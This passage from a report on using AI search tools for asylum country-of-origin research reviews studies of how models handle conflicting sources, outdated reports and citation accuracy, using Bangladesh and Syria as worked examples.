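Models often failed to respond in the right way for the type, but did significantly better when the prompt told them to reason about the type first. Only five questions involved misinformation, and the researchers think this is because search engines rank such pages lower. I would not expect the same for a country where the government owns the newspapers.

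Most of the police officer's job here is deciding which row applies. If a tool classified the disagreement as outdated information, it would drop the NGO's report and give a confident answer, and the officer might never learn that the newspaper could have staged the photographs. A tool that sorts disagreements should show its classification and the evidence for it, so that the officer can reject it.

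### Do instructions to be balanced help?

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to present both sides. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ConflictScore* with GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B. Each model wrote three-paragraph reports on 100 contested topics from conflicting passages. The researchers split each report into individual claims and calculated the percentage that at least one passage supported and another contradicted. A lower percentage is supposed to mean that the report acknowledged disagreement better.

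| Instructions | GPT-5.4-Mini | GPT-5.4-Nano | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about conflict | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Be cautious and consider all perspectives | 50% | 51% | 52% |
| Detailed rules on hedging and attribution | 50% | 51% | 56% |

These differences are tiny, but that may be partly because of the scoring method. If a report states that the ministry describes a working unit and that the NGO found no staff, the scoring can treat these as two one-sided claims and count both against the report, even though the EUAA wants researchers to present contradictory information this way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest it may explain why the detailed rules did not help more. So the experiment doesn't show that such instructions are useless, and someone should repeat it with human readers who judge whether each report represents the disagreement fairly.

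The researchers had more success when they let models answer a second time. They had models answer multiple-choice questions using web documents, checked the answers for conflicts with the documents, told the models about any conflicts, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 84.2% to 85.2% for GPT-4.1 mini.

The second pass also introduced some errors. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents stated that chewing it was illegal too. Pointing out a conflict may therefore lead a model to decide by counting documents, which is a poor method when some could have been copied from others.

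### Identifying the better source and relying on it

The most recent experiment separates two abilities that earlier ones mixed together. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (October 2026), Zhang, Jiang and Lu tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In the central test, two observers contradict each other about a simple fact. One has been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which account it would choose. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

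If these records reflect the observers' true accuracy, and there are only two possible answers, the odds in favour of the better observer are

(7/8 × 1/2) / (1/8 × 1/2) = 7 to 1

So a model that has to choose should always choose the better observer, and swapping the records should reverse its choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. The table shows results for six of the models. The last two columns show the effect when reports came from separate original records instead of a shared one, and when the researchers changed only the order of the text.

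| Model | Identified the better observer | Effect of swapping records | Effect of separate origins | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point | 0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points | 1 point |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points | 14 points |
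| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0 points | 0 points | 8 points |

All six could almost always identify which observer had the better record, but two barely used that information when choosing. An authority that tests a tool by asking it which sources are reliable would therefore learn very little about how the tool uses them.

The results on separate origins bear on circular reporting. In another version of the test, two messengers passed on either the same original record or two different ones. This difference shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42, although GPT-6 Sol had barely reacted to origins in the test shown in the table. A model's sensitivity to copying evidently depends on how the evidence is arranged, so it is not safe to rely on one good result.

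These are encouraging signs that current models can discount copies. But the scenarios state where each report came from, which many real documents don't.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change how three Qwen models used the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts about each source raised the effect of swapping records from 1 to 26 points. Putting those facts in a structured record for each source made no further difference, but adding a rule about how to weigh them raised the effect to 64 points. Qwen3.6-27B responded similarly, but a smaller model did not.

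This looks more promising than general instructions to be balanced, perhaps because the model received specific facts about the sources and a rule for using them. US intelligence analysts include such facts in their source descriptors. A tool could attach a descriptor to every passage and tell the model how to use it, though nobody seems to have tested this on real country reports.

Even GPT-6 Sol, with its perfect result, would not be safe to rely on in the woman's case, because odds of 7 to 1 leave a one-in-eight chance that the observer with the worse record is right. The test also required the model to choose one account, so it can't show whether the model would have mentioned the other in a summary, as the officer needs it to.

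### Testing without an answer key

Zhang and colleagues could give each observer a track record because they invented the observers. Nobody has such a record for the NGO or the ministry, because most of what they report is never definitively checked. The false documents in RAMDocs are also known, because its designers inserted the errors. The police unit has no answer key, and the experts who might write one would rely on the same disputed reports as the tool.

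Accuracy scores from these experiments therefore don't carry over to country reports. A tool's accuracy on birth years may not predict how often it leaves out the NGO or how well it handles police protection. Country reports are also longer than most of the test passages, share more vocabulary, and cite each other more. None of these experiments measured whether using the tool changed an officer's decision.

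Some of the methods would still work. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, 9,000 of the 24,000 requests to each model had no correct answer, and the researchers measured only how the choices changed. Researchers could do the same with real reports on police protection by shuffling their order, or asking the question in English and then in Arabic. If the answer changes when only the order does, something is wrong with the tool, whoever is right about the police. The results of swapping the publishers' names are harder to interpret, because an answer sometimes should change when a claim comes from an NGO with staff in the capital rather than from a ministry.

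Country specialists could also mark which reports a fair answer would have to mention, even if they disagree about which ones are true. A tester could then count how many of those reports are in the collection, how many the tool retrieves and how many appear in its answer. At least two specialists should mark the reports independently, because if their lists differ widely, a tool's score against either list would mean little.

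## Experiments with outdated sources

If specialists marked which reports a fair answer should mention, they would also have to decide which of those reports are still accurate. An outdated report can be harder to spot than a false one, because everything in it was once true and its author may have been careful.

### Four dates

A statement about a country has four dates: the date of the event, the period the report covers, the publication date and the retrieval date. In Bangladesh, for example, protests forced Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina to resign in August 2024, an interim government took over, and the Bangladesh Nationalist Party won an election in February 2026. According to bdnews24.com's *British Home Office report finds ‘greater freedom’ for political activity in Bangladesh* (2026), three Home Office officials interviewed 24 people in Dhaka from 7 to 15 June 2026, and the report came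 out on 14 October. An officer who retrieves it in December gets information that is about six months old, even though the report was published only two months earlier.

A newspaper article from August could describe later events than the interviews held in June, even though the interviews were published after it. A tool that sorts by publication date, newest first, would rank the interviews above the August article. It would rank bdnews24.com's article of 19 October higher still, although that article only summarises the interviews.

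Some publishers, like the EUAA, state the period their reports cover. The *Bangladesh Enabling Environment Snapshot* on Capacity4dev, an EU website, states that it covers October 2025 to March 2026, so readers know that it includes the election but nothing from the summer.

A new report can also repeat old findings. In December 2024 the Home Office issued *Country policy and information note* (2024), on Bangladeshi politics. Its section on the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami quotes an Australian government report from November 2022, which found that the party's followers kept a low profile and did not campaign publicly. By December 2024 Hasina's government had fallen and the interim government had lifted a ban on the party. The Home Office dates the Australian report and covers the end of the ban elsewhere in the note, so a careful reader would not be misled. But a search tool could retrieve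 the quotation without its date and label it December 2024.

### The history of one British note

The British government lists its notes on a page first published in 2016, UK Visas and Immigration's *Bangladesh* (2016), which has a log of updates. The log, the political note and news reports give this history:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2024 | Cut-off for evidence in the political note |
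| 9 December 2024 | Officials finish the assessment |
| 16 December 2024 | The note takes effect |
| 20 December 2024 | The log records its publication |
| 12 May 2025 | Bangladesh suspends the registration of Hasina's party, the Awami League |
| 17 June 2025 | Date of the "Updated" stamp on the note's web version |
| 12 February 2026 | The BNP wins the election |
| 22 October 2026 | The page lists a new political note |

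Officials wrote in the note that the Awami League remained registered with the Election Commission, which was true at the time. International IDEA's *Bangladesh* (2025) describes the interim government's ban on the party's activities in May 2025, and BSS's *EC suspends AL's registration* (2025) reports that the Commission suspended its registration on 12 May. The stamp on the note is from five weeks after the suspension. The log shows that officials updated a different note that day, on religious minorities, so the stamp probably reflects a change to the page and not to this note's text. A tool that took the stamp as the note's date would have good reason to treat the party as still registered in June 2025.

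The note was still listed on 28 April 2026, according to govdiff (2026), an independent tracker of government web pages. The note's newest evidence was 23 months old by the time a replacement appeared. The earlier note, on political parties, had lasted even longer. It dated from September 2020, and UK Visas and Immigration still listed it three months after Hasina fell.

Other dates on the page could confuse software. A log entry from January 2024 gives the date of a new note as June 2024. The web address of the April 2026 note on sexual orientation contains "september-2023". Officials also replaced the October fact-finding report within eight days, under the same title.

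A statement can even go out of date while its wording stays correct. In *Country policy and information note* (2023), which covers protection by the authorities in Bangladesh, the Home Office wrote that the authorities' willingness to protect someone depends particularly on that person's links with "the ruling party", which was then the Awami League. UK Visas and Immigration still listed the note in October 2026, when the BNP was in power. If the sentence still holds, the authorities now favour the Awami League's opponents, but a model could easily combine it with an older passage and conclude the opposite.

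### Syria in December 2024

Syria's government fell on 8 December 2024, after an eleven-day rebel offensive. Many of the most detailed reports on the country described President Assad's police, prisons and army, and much of their information about current dangers became outdated almost immediately.

The old reports were still the best-written sources, with footnotes and carefully defined risk groups. If an officer had asked a search tool that week whether the security services would arrest a returning opposition activist, the old reports would have matched the question almost word for word, while the newest material was mostly short news items about who controlled which city.

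The Home Office withdrew all its Syria notes on 9 December, according to Right to Remain's *Fall of the Assad Regime*. It also paused decisions on Syrian claims, the immigration law site EIN reported. A minister later explained that there had been "no stable, objective information" on which to assess the risk of return (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Home Office published new notes on 14 July 2025. BBC News' *UK to start processing Syrian asylum claims again* reports that the pause lasted more than seven months.

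Withdrawing a note doesn't remove the copies in other collections or in a model's training data. The old reports also remain useful for some questions. To check whether a Syrian's account of an arrest in 2015 is plausible, an officer needs reports about 2015, and a tool that ranks the newest sources first would put later reports ahead of them.

New notes can contain old findings here too. The Home Office's July 2025 note on returnees, *Country policy and information note* (2025), quotes a tribunal decision from 2012. The note's web version has an "Updated" stamp from February 2026 above "Version 1.0, July 2025". A model could therefore receive a passage about Assad's Syria that is dated some thirteen years too late.

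### How fast statements expire

A simple calculation shows how much age should matter. The rates below are hypothetical. If a condition has the same chance r of changing materially each month, the chance that a statement about it still holds after t months is

(1 − r)ᵗ

With a 3% monthly chance of change, a statement has a 0.97¹⁸, or about 58%, chance of still holding after 18 months.

| Statement about | Monthly chance of change | Still holds after 3 months | After 18 months | After 48 months |
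|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of a penal code | 0.2% | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| How police treat a minority | 3% | 91% | 58% | 23% |
| The position of a front line | 30% | 34% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |

A front line can move overnight, and both sides may lie about where it is. A penal code changes slowly because a legislature usually has to amend it, and the new text is normally dated. But how police apply the code can change much faster than its wording, so a tool should not assume that everything in a document goes out of date at the same rate.

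A source's age should be counted from when somebody gathered the information. When the new Bangladesh note appeared, the newest evidence in the old one was 23 months old. If a statement has a 3% chance of becoming outdated each month, the chance that it still held was 50%. Counting from the old note's date stamp of June 2025 would give an age of 16 months and a 61% chance.

The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of the calculation. When a government falls, many statements stop being true on the same day. Anyone who knew on 9 December 2024 that Assad was gone should have stopped trusting even week-old reports about the risk from his police.

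### What one outdated passage does

Outdated passages would do little harm if models reliably chose the current passage when given both. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HoH*. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024 to find facts that had changed, then used language models to write questions about them, each with a current and an outdated answer. They used 10,000 of the 96,124 questions, scoring a correct answer 1, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1.

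The table below shows average scores, as percentages, when each model received three passages. One passage always contained the current answer. In the first row the other two were irrelevant, and in the remaining rows one of them was outdated.

| Passages and their order | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outdated passage, most relevant first | 88.7 | 84.5 | 73.1 |
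| One outdated passage, most relevant first | 67.0 | 48.2 | 34.6 |
| One outdated passage, newest first | 79.5 | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| One outdated passage, oldest first | 54.0 | 40.5 | 52.2 |

A single outdated passage lowered every model's score by more than 20 points, even though the prompt included the current date, each passage's last-modified date, and an instruction to prioritize the newest information. Putting the newest passage first raised the largest model's score by 12 points but lowered Qwen's by 28, perhaps because Qwen gave more weight to whatever came last. An authority would have to test the passage order with its own model and retest it whenever it changed models.

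Favouring recent documents in the search kept many outdated documents out of the top results, but it also pushed out valid ones. Without any adjustment for age, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and one with the current answer for 87%. Marking down older documents lowered these figures to 50% and 70%.

The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search found only outdated passages. They were more likely to admit uncertainty when it found neither current nor outdated evidence.

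The models are from 2024, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current models. The test is also artificial because the old and new passages were nearly identical versions of the same article. Two reports on a police unit would usually contain more clues about which is current.

### Text that looks recent

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether a date alone can improve a passage's ranking. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, each ranked 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. The researchers then added false publication dates, giving the lowest-ranked passage the date 2025 and each passage above it a date one year earlier, so the top passage was dated 1926. Then the models ranked the passages again.

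The average date of the passages in the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries. One year equals one place in the original ranking, so even the largest shift raised the average original rank of the top ten only from 5.5 to about 10.3. The largest move by a single passage was 95 places.

This test probably overstates the preference for new dates. The original top ten had the ten oldest dates, so even a random reshuffling would have made the top ten look newer. Giving every passage the same date would have shown how much the rankings change without any difference in dates.

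In a more direct test, four models chose between pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025. This reversed up to 25% of the choices on average, though a model might also switch between equally relevant passages for other reasons.

Website owners can exploit such a preference by making a trivial edit to get a new date. The stamps on the British notes could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

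### Newer search systems

Older tests of changing facts have become too easy because newer models learned many of the answers in training. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, without internet access, correctly answered 74.3% of questions on FreshQA, one of these older tests, but only 20.5% of questions about recent news. A vendor's high FreshQA score may therefore be very weak evidence of how well its system searches.

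*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions from FreshQA and two harder sets. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% correctly with web search and 48.6% without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 64.6% with search and Claude Opus 4.6 got 49.3%. Stronger models have appeared since.

The researchers then looked for the cause of the errors made by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence, reran the model with only that evidence, and then added the other search results back. Most often, the model answered correctly from the right evidence alone but erred when it also had the other results, so better search alone would not fix these errors.

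Some answers in the key were also outdated. In 76% of the cases where the key was wrong, the correct answer had changed since the key was written. Anyone who builds a test from country reports would have to keep updating the answers.

### When the newest page is the wrong one

Hu and colleagues point out that in earlier tests, including HoH, a model could nearly always succeed by choosing the newest document. They therefore built a harder test with fixed sets of documents. Some sets contained recent pages on a slightly different question, such as a United States record when the question was about the world record. Others contained old claims with new dates, or invented claims.

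The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-5.4-mini answered correctly. With only the correct evidence, it got 70.8%.

| Added to the correct evidence | No remedy | Ranking by relevance and date | Filtering by a model | Structured comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated pages | 64.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Outdated and off-target pages | 55.6 | 54.9 | 52.8 | 56.9 |
| These plus redated and invented pages | 43.1 | 40.3 | 57.6 | 35.4 |
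| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 33.3 | 43.1 | 34.7 |

Outdated pages alone lowered scores by only about six points, which suggests that newer models handle them much better than the models in HoH did, though the two tests are too different for an exact comparison. The larger drops came from pages that were new but off-target, redated or invented. Redated and invented pages always appeared together, so the table doesn't show how much the false dates alone lowered scores.

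In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages and left the text unchanged, which lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. The drop indicates how much misleading dates can reduce accuracy, but it is not really a fault in the model, since using dates is sensible.

Ranking by relevance and date did not help in any row. Filtering, in which a model first judges each document's relevance and reliability, helped a lot against redated and invented pages. Qwen3.8-27B gained about as much from filtering, but GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 34.8% to 19.8% in the test with visible addresses. In the structured comparison, the model listed each document's claim, date and source before answering, which did worse than no remedy in that test. Zhang and colleagues got a more encouraging result by combining structured records with a rule for weighing them. With 144 questions, differences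 of two or three points are only a few answers.

### Choosing a remedy

The evidence for ranking by recency, the obvious remedy, is mostly poor. In HoH, it reduced the number of outdated documents but also the number of valid ones. It suits questions about a front line better than questions about a penal code, and it is the wrong approach for questions about the past.

None of these experiments tested a strict date filter, but the decay calculation shows why a single age limit would work badly. A two-year limit would exclude a valid copy of an old penal code and admit a useless map of last year's fighting. A cut-off based on an event often works better than one based on a source's age. For questions about present risks in Syria, designers could have set aside sources from before 8 December 2024, when the Assad government fell, while keeping them available for questions about earlier events.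 Someone would have to notice such events and set the cut-offs quickly.

Version tracking is more precise where publishers issue numbered editions. The ecoi.net entry for the UK Home Office's *Country Policy and Information Note; Syria* (2025), on humanitarian conditions, identifies the note's predecessor and successor. The successor appeared in July 2026, according to govukdiff (2025), another tracker. A tool could use these labels to keep old versions out of answers about the present. This would prevent the mix-ups that HoH tests, though nobody seems to have measured the benefit on country reports. The labels would not have helped with Bangladesh in April 2026, when the latest political note was out of date, and they would not help with most newspaper articles, which have no later version.

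A tool could also show the period each source covers next to its publication date. If a document doesn't state the period, the tool should leave the field blank rather than fill in the publication date. The models tested in HoH made many mistakes even with dates in the prompt, so such labels may help officers more than models. This too seems untested with officers.

The case for warning users when no recent source exists is stronger, because in HoH outdated evidence alone did more harm than no evidence. In the woman's case, the system could usefully warn that the newest independent report on the police unit's staffing is from last spring, and that the search found nothing newer except photographs in a pro-government newspaper. The officer could then look for newer information or ask a researcher. Waiting for it can harm applicants, as it did the Syrians whose claims the Home Office put on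 hold for seven months.

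## Whether citations support the answer and were really used

Suppose the tool finds the ministry's report, the NGO's report and the newspaper article, and generates an answer about the police unit with a source after almost every sentence. The officer can now check the answer, and so can the woman's lawyer. The links help them only if the sources contain what the sentences claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of this:

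citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

In their scheme, every statement about the outside world needs support, however obvious it seems. A tool that cites one sentence well and leaves the rest uncited therefore has perfect precision but poor recall. If it instead attached every page it found to every sentence, its recall might be high, but its precision would be very low.

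### Scoring a paragraph by hand

The table below scores an invented five-sentence answer about the woman's capital.

| Sentence in the answer | Cited sources | What the sources contain | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry has created a police unit in the capital to protect religious minorities. | Ministry, NGO | Both describe the unit's creation | Full from each |
| Police in the capital accept complaints from the minority. | NGO | "According to one local group", police accept such complaints | Partial |
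| The unit runs a telephone line and has made arrests. | Ministry, newspaper | The ministry mentions the telephone line, the newspaper the arrests | Partial from each, full together |
| Courts have convicted several attackers. | Newspaper | Arrests, but no convictions | None |
| Victims can also complain to the ombudsman. | None | | None |

The citations fully support two of the five sentences, so recall is 40%. A citation that supports only part of its sentence counts toward precision only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Both citations in the third sentence therefore count, but the NGO citation in the second does not. In total, four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%.

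If the tool had kept the words "according to one local group", recall would be 60% and precision 83%. A grader who overlooked the missing words would also give those higher scores. But the words matter a lot to the officer, because the European Court of Human Rights considers who a source is and how it could know what it reports.

The worst fault in this answer is that it leaves out the NGO's finding that the unit had no staff, and neither measure penalises that omission. The tool could correct every citation, score 100% on both measures and still mislead the officer. A citation to a copy can also get full credit, although US analysts have to cite the most original source.

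Citation faithfulness is separate from correctness. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Other researchers and vendors use the word differently. Mathur and colleagues, for example, gave their AI policy system a "faithfulness" score of 0.80, but that score measures only whether the retrieved passages support the answer. An authority buying a tool should ask what the vendor means by faithfulness.

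### How errors accumulate

A decision often depends on several findings at once. If an answer has eight essential citations, and each is sound 90% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all eight are sound is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

or 43%. To have a 90% chance that all eight are sound, the tool would need each one to be sound about 98.7% of the time.

Errors are probably not independent. If the model misreads one report and cites it three times, the three errors fall in the same answer, which leaves more answers with no errors. If each answer's citations were either all sound or all unsound, 90% of answers would have no errors. The true figure for a tool like this is presumably between 90% and the figure for independent errors.

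A tool looks better when support is measured per statement than per answer. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and others, in which about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support. Across the seven models in that study, 50 to 90% of responses contained something that their sources did not fully support. An officer who relies on the whole answer needs the rate per answer, though a vendor will prefer to quote the rate per statement.

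### The first audits

Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023. The questions ranged from old Google searches to Oxford entrance essays. Thirty-four trained annotators read the cited pages and graded how well they supported the answers. On average, 51.5% of the sentences in the answers were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision).

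Perplexity had the highest recall, at 68.7%, and YouChat the lowest, at 11.1%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%, but annotators rated its answers the least useful. Liu and colleagues think this is because Bing Chat copied closely from pages that did not always address the question. When asked what drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution, and its citations fully supported them. Results from only four engines are weak evidence that higher precision generally goes with less useful answers, but the example shows that a well-supported answer can be irrelevant.

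Companies that sell legal research tools argued that a curated collection would solve the problem. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested this claim at Stanford with 202 legal questions. They registered most of the questions in advance and chose none for being hard on a particular product. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on about a third. GPT-4, without any documents, hallucinated more often than any of the three.

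Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision in which the state's supreme court struck it down. Westlaw's tool attributed a defendant's position to the court. The equivalent error with country reports would be to present an NGO's quotation from the ministry as the NGO's own finding, with a working link to a page that contains the quoted words.

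Curated collections also had a drawback. Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, gave an incomplete answer or none to 62% of the questions. All these results are now out of date, and LexisNexis had already released a second version of its tool by the time the Stanford results appeared.

### Public products since 2025

Later studies are either audits of public products or benchmarks. An audit records what users would have received on certain dates, including the effects of a search index and instructions that only the company can see. The auditors usually can't tell which part of the product failed, and the company may change the product the next week. A benchmark gives models fixed tasks, and often fixed documents, so that others can repeat the test and compare models. Its results may not hold for a product that combines one of those models with a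 different search system.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the audit closest in subject to country conditions, following an earlier round led by the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including outdated information.

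Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, 72% of its responses had a significant sourcing issue, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. ASIS also reports some progress since the BBC's first study, from February 2025, in which 51% of responses had significant issues. The comparable figure in the later round was 37%.

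The 31% is a share of responses and the 74.5% precision from 2023 is a share of citations, so the two can't be compared directly. The graders worked for news organisations, which lose readers when people get their news from an assistant, and this may have made them stricter. But journalists are well placed to notice a dropped attribution or an opinion presented as fact, and few other audits cover so many languages.

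In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested search engines and "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and then generate a long report. They asked nine public products or settings 303 questions, of which 168 were on debated issues and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A language model graded the responses. The table shows their results from August 2025 for the agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

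| Product and setting | Relevant statements that no listed source supported | Citations that supported their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The same model did far better as a research agent than with a quick search, so an authority can't assume that a good result for one setting applies to another. Even the best agent gave one-sided answers to 55% of the debate questions, so good citations evidently don't guarantee a fair selection.

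Some of these figures may be unreliable. Perplexity's reports had about six citations each, and more than half of those citations supposedly supported their statements. That is hard to reconcile with 97.5% of relevant statements having no support, unless nearly all the good citations were attached to statements that the grader had classed as irrelevant. The text of *DeepTRACE* also gives Gemini's second figure as 40.3%, ten points lower than in the table. The gap between GPT-5's two settings is too large for such problems to erase, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

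A more recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), examined the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results for medical questions. It estimated that citations supported 56.7% of the cited statements it could score. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation. Counting those as unsupported, as Liu and colleagues would, lowers recall to about 40%. That is no better than the average for the 2023 engines, though medical questions may be harder than the mix of questions in Liu and colleagues' study.

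### Benchmarks of newer models

Invented sources, which have caused trouble for lawyers in court, are now rare in some tests. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations that AI agents gave for biomedical research questions and found only about 35 made-up identifiers, or 0.7%. But 15.9% of the real identifiers led to a paper that did not support the claim. A tool that only checks whether links work would miss almost all of these errors. Almost all identifiers from Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 existed, compared with 84.7% of those from GLM-5.1.

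Citation scores for research agents vary widely between benchmarks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 doctoral-level tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, with 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The tasks and scoring rules differ, so the figures don't contradict each other, but anyone who saw only the 94% would overestimate these agents.

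Requiring the model to attach exact quotations may help, because the reader then doesn't have to search a long report. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with clinical sources. The quotations that Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. When a second model searched everything Claude Opus 5 had read, it found full support for 85.1% of the claims. Three GPT-5 models exceeded 92.5% on this second measure.

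The models had therefore mostly read evidence for their claims but quoted too little of it, or the wrong part. This is a much milder fault than inventing the claims, and designers can probably reduce it. It still matters to the officer, because a quotation that supports half a sentence can make the whole sentence look verified. Quoting the NGO's words about complaints would at least have shown the phrase "according to one local group", unless the tool had started the quotation after it.

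### How automatic graders judge support

Having people grade tens of thousands of citations is expensive, so most recent studies use a language model. Software divides the answer into statements and downloads the text of each cited page. Researchers then prompt the model with one statement and one page to determine whether the page supports the statement. Venkit and colleagues made about 80,000 such judgments. They excluded around 15% of the links because the software could not open the pages, often due to a paywall. Readers might not have been able to open those pages either.

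How well such graders match people depends on the task:

- In *DeepTRACE*, the correlation between the grader and human labels on 100 test cases was 0.62, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement.
- In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), people and the automatic grader agreed on 93% of a random sample.
- In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), which used 45 systems and 36 topics, GPT-4o gave exactly the same grade as people 56% of the time. This rose to 72% when people edited the model's grades instead of starting from scratch.

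The rise to 72% may mean that the model's grades helped people notice things, or that people were reluctant to overrule them. Most of the disagreements concerned partial support, which is the grade a citation should get when the answer leaves out a qualifier in the source. An independent human who reviewed the disputed cases sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first human, so the model was not always wrong when it disagreed with a person. Trained people also disagree with each other. In the Stanford study, a fourth person who re-marked 48 responses agreed with the first three on 85.4% of them.

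Auditors can correct for a grader's known errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that a grader accepts 80% of the citations that people would accept and 10% of those that people would reject. If it accepts 45% of all citations, the share that people would accept is

(0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.50

or 50%. The auditors of Google's overviews made a correction because their grader was stricter than people, which is how they arrived at 56.7%. But error rates from medical pages may not apply to country reports, where much depends on who said something and when. Before relying on an automatic grader, an asylum authority could take correct sentences from real reports, delete phrases such as "according to one local group", and count how many of the altered sentences the grader still accepts.

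### Whether the answer depended on the source

Citations that a tool adds after generating the answer can't be faithful. Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations can also be unfaithful when a model has the documents from the start. They gave questions from Google users to Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give cited answers.

The researchers first recorded which short phrases the model attached citations to, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added one of these phrases to the end of a different document and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, it was probably matching words rather than reporting where its answer came from. The model did this in 12% of cases when the altered document was chosen at random, 57% when it had rated the document as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the document for something else.

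The 57% is the rate at which the model cited the document with added text in the worst of three conditions. The abstract presents it as the share of citations that may lack faithfulness, but the experiment doesn't show that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also tested only one model, now old, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that adding text to a document might itself change how the model produces the answer.

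Later work also suggests that this problem exists, but does not establish how common it is. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss examined the internal workings of a model with eight billion parameters. According to the summary in *Cited but Unused* (2026), they found that the model chose citations by shallow rules, in a process that ran in parallel with generating the answer. Larger models may work differently.

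Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, gave open models facts from European human rights cases and asked whether they showed a violation of Article 8, on private and family life. They then asked the same about Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment. The six models in the main comparison nearly always named the right article, but their verdicts changed in only 31 to 59% of cases. Merely rewording the question changed 14 to 23% of verdicts. An unchanged verdict does not prove that a model ignored the law, because the same verdict can be correct for both articles. The samples were small, with 30 cases per model.

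The opposite failure is an answer that draws on a source without citing it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that 14 to 53% of the claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported by pages that the tool had retrieved but not cited. This does not prove that the model used those pages, since the claims may have come from its training data. Either way, an officer who saw only the cited sources would miss some of the evidence.

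A tester can check faithfulness on country reports by removing the cited passage and running the question again. If the sentence about the police unit appears in 90% of runs with the ministry's report and 85% without it, the model would usually have written the sentence anyway. A small difference does not prove that the citation is unfaithful if another retrieved passage contains the same fact, so the tester should remove all such passages together. The tester can also change the passage. If "no staff" becomes "twelve staff" and the answer stays the same, the model was not relying on that passage.

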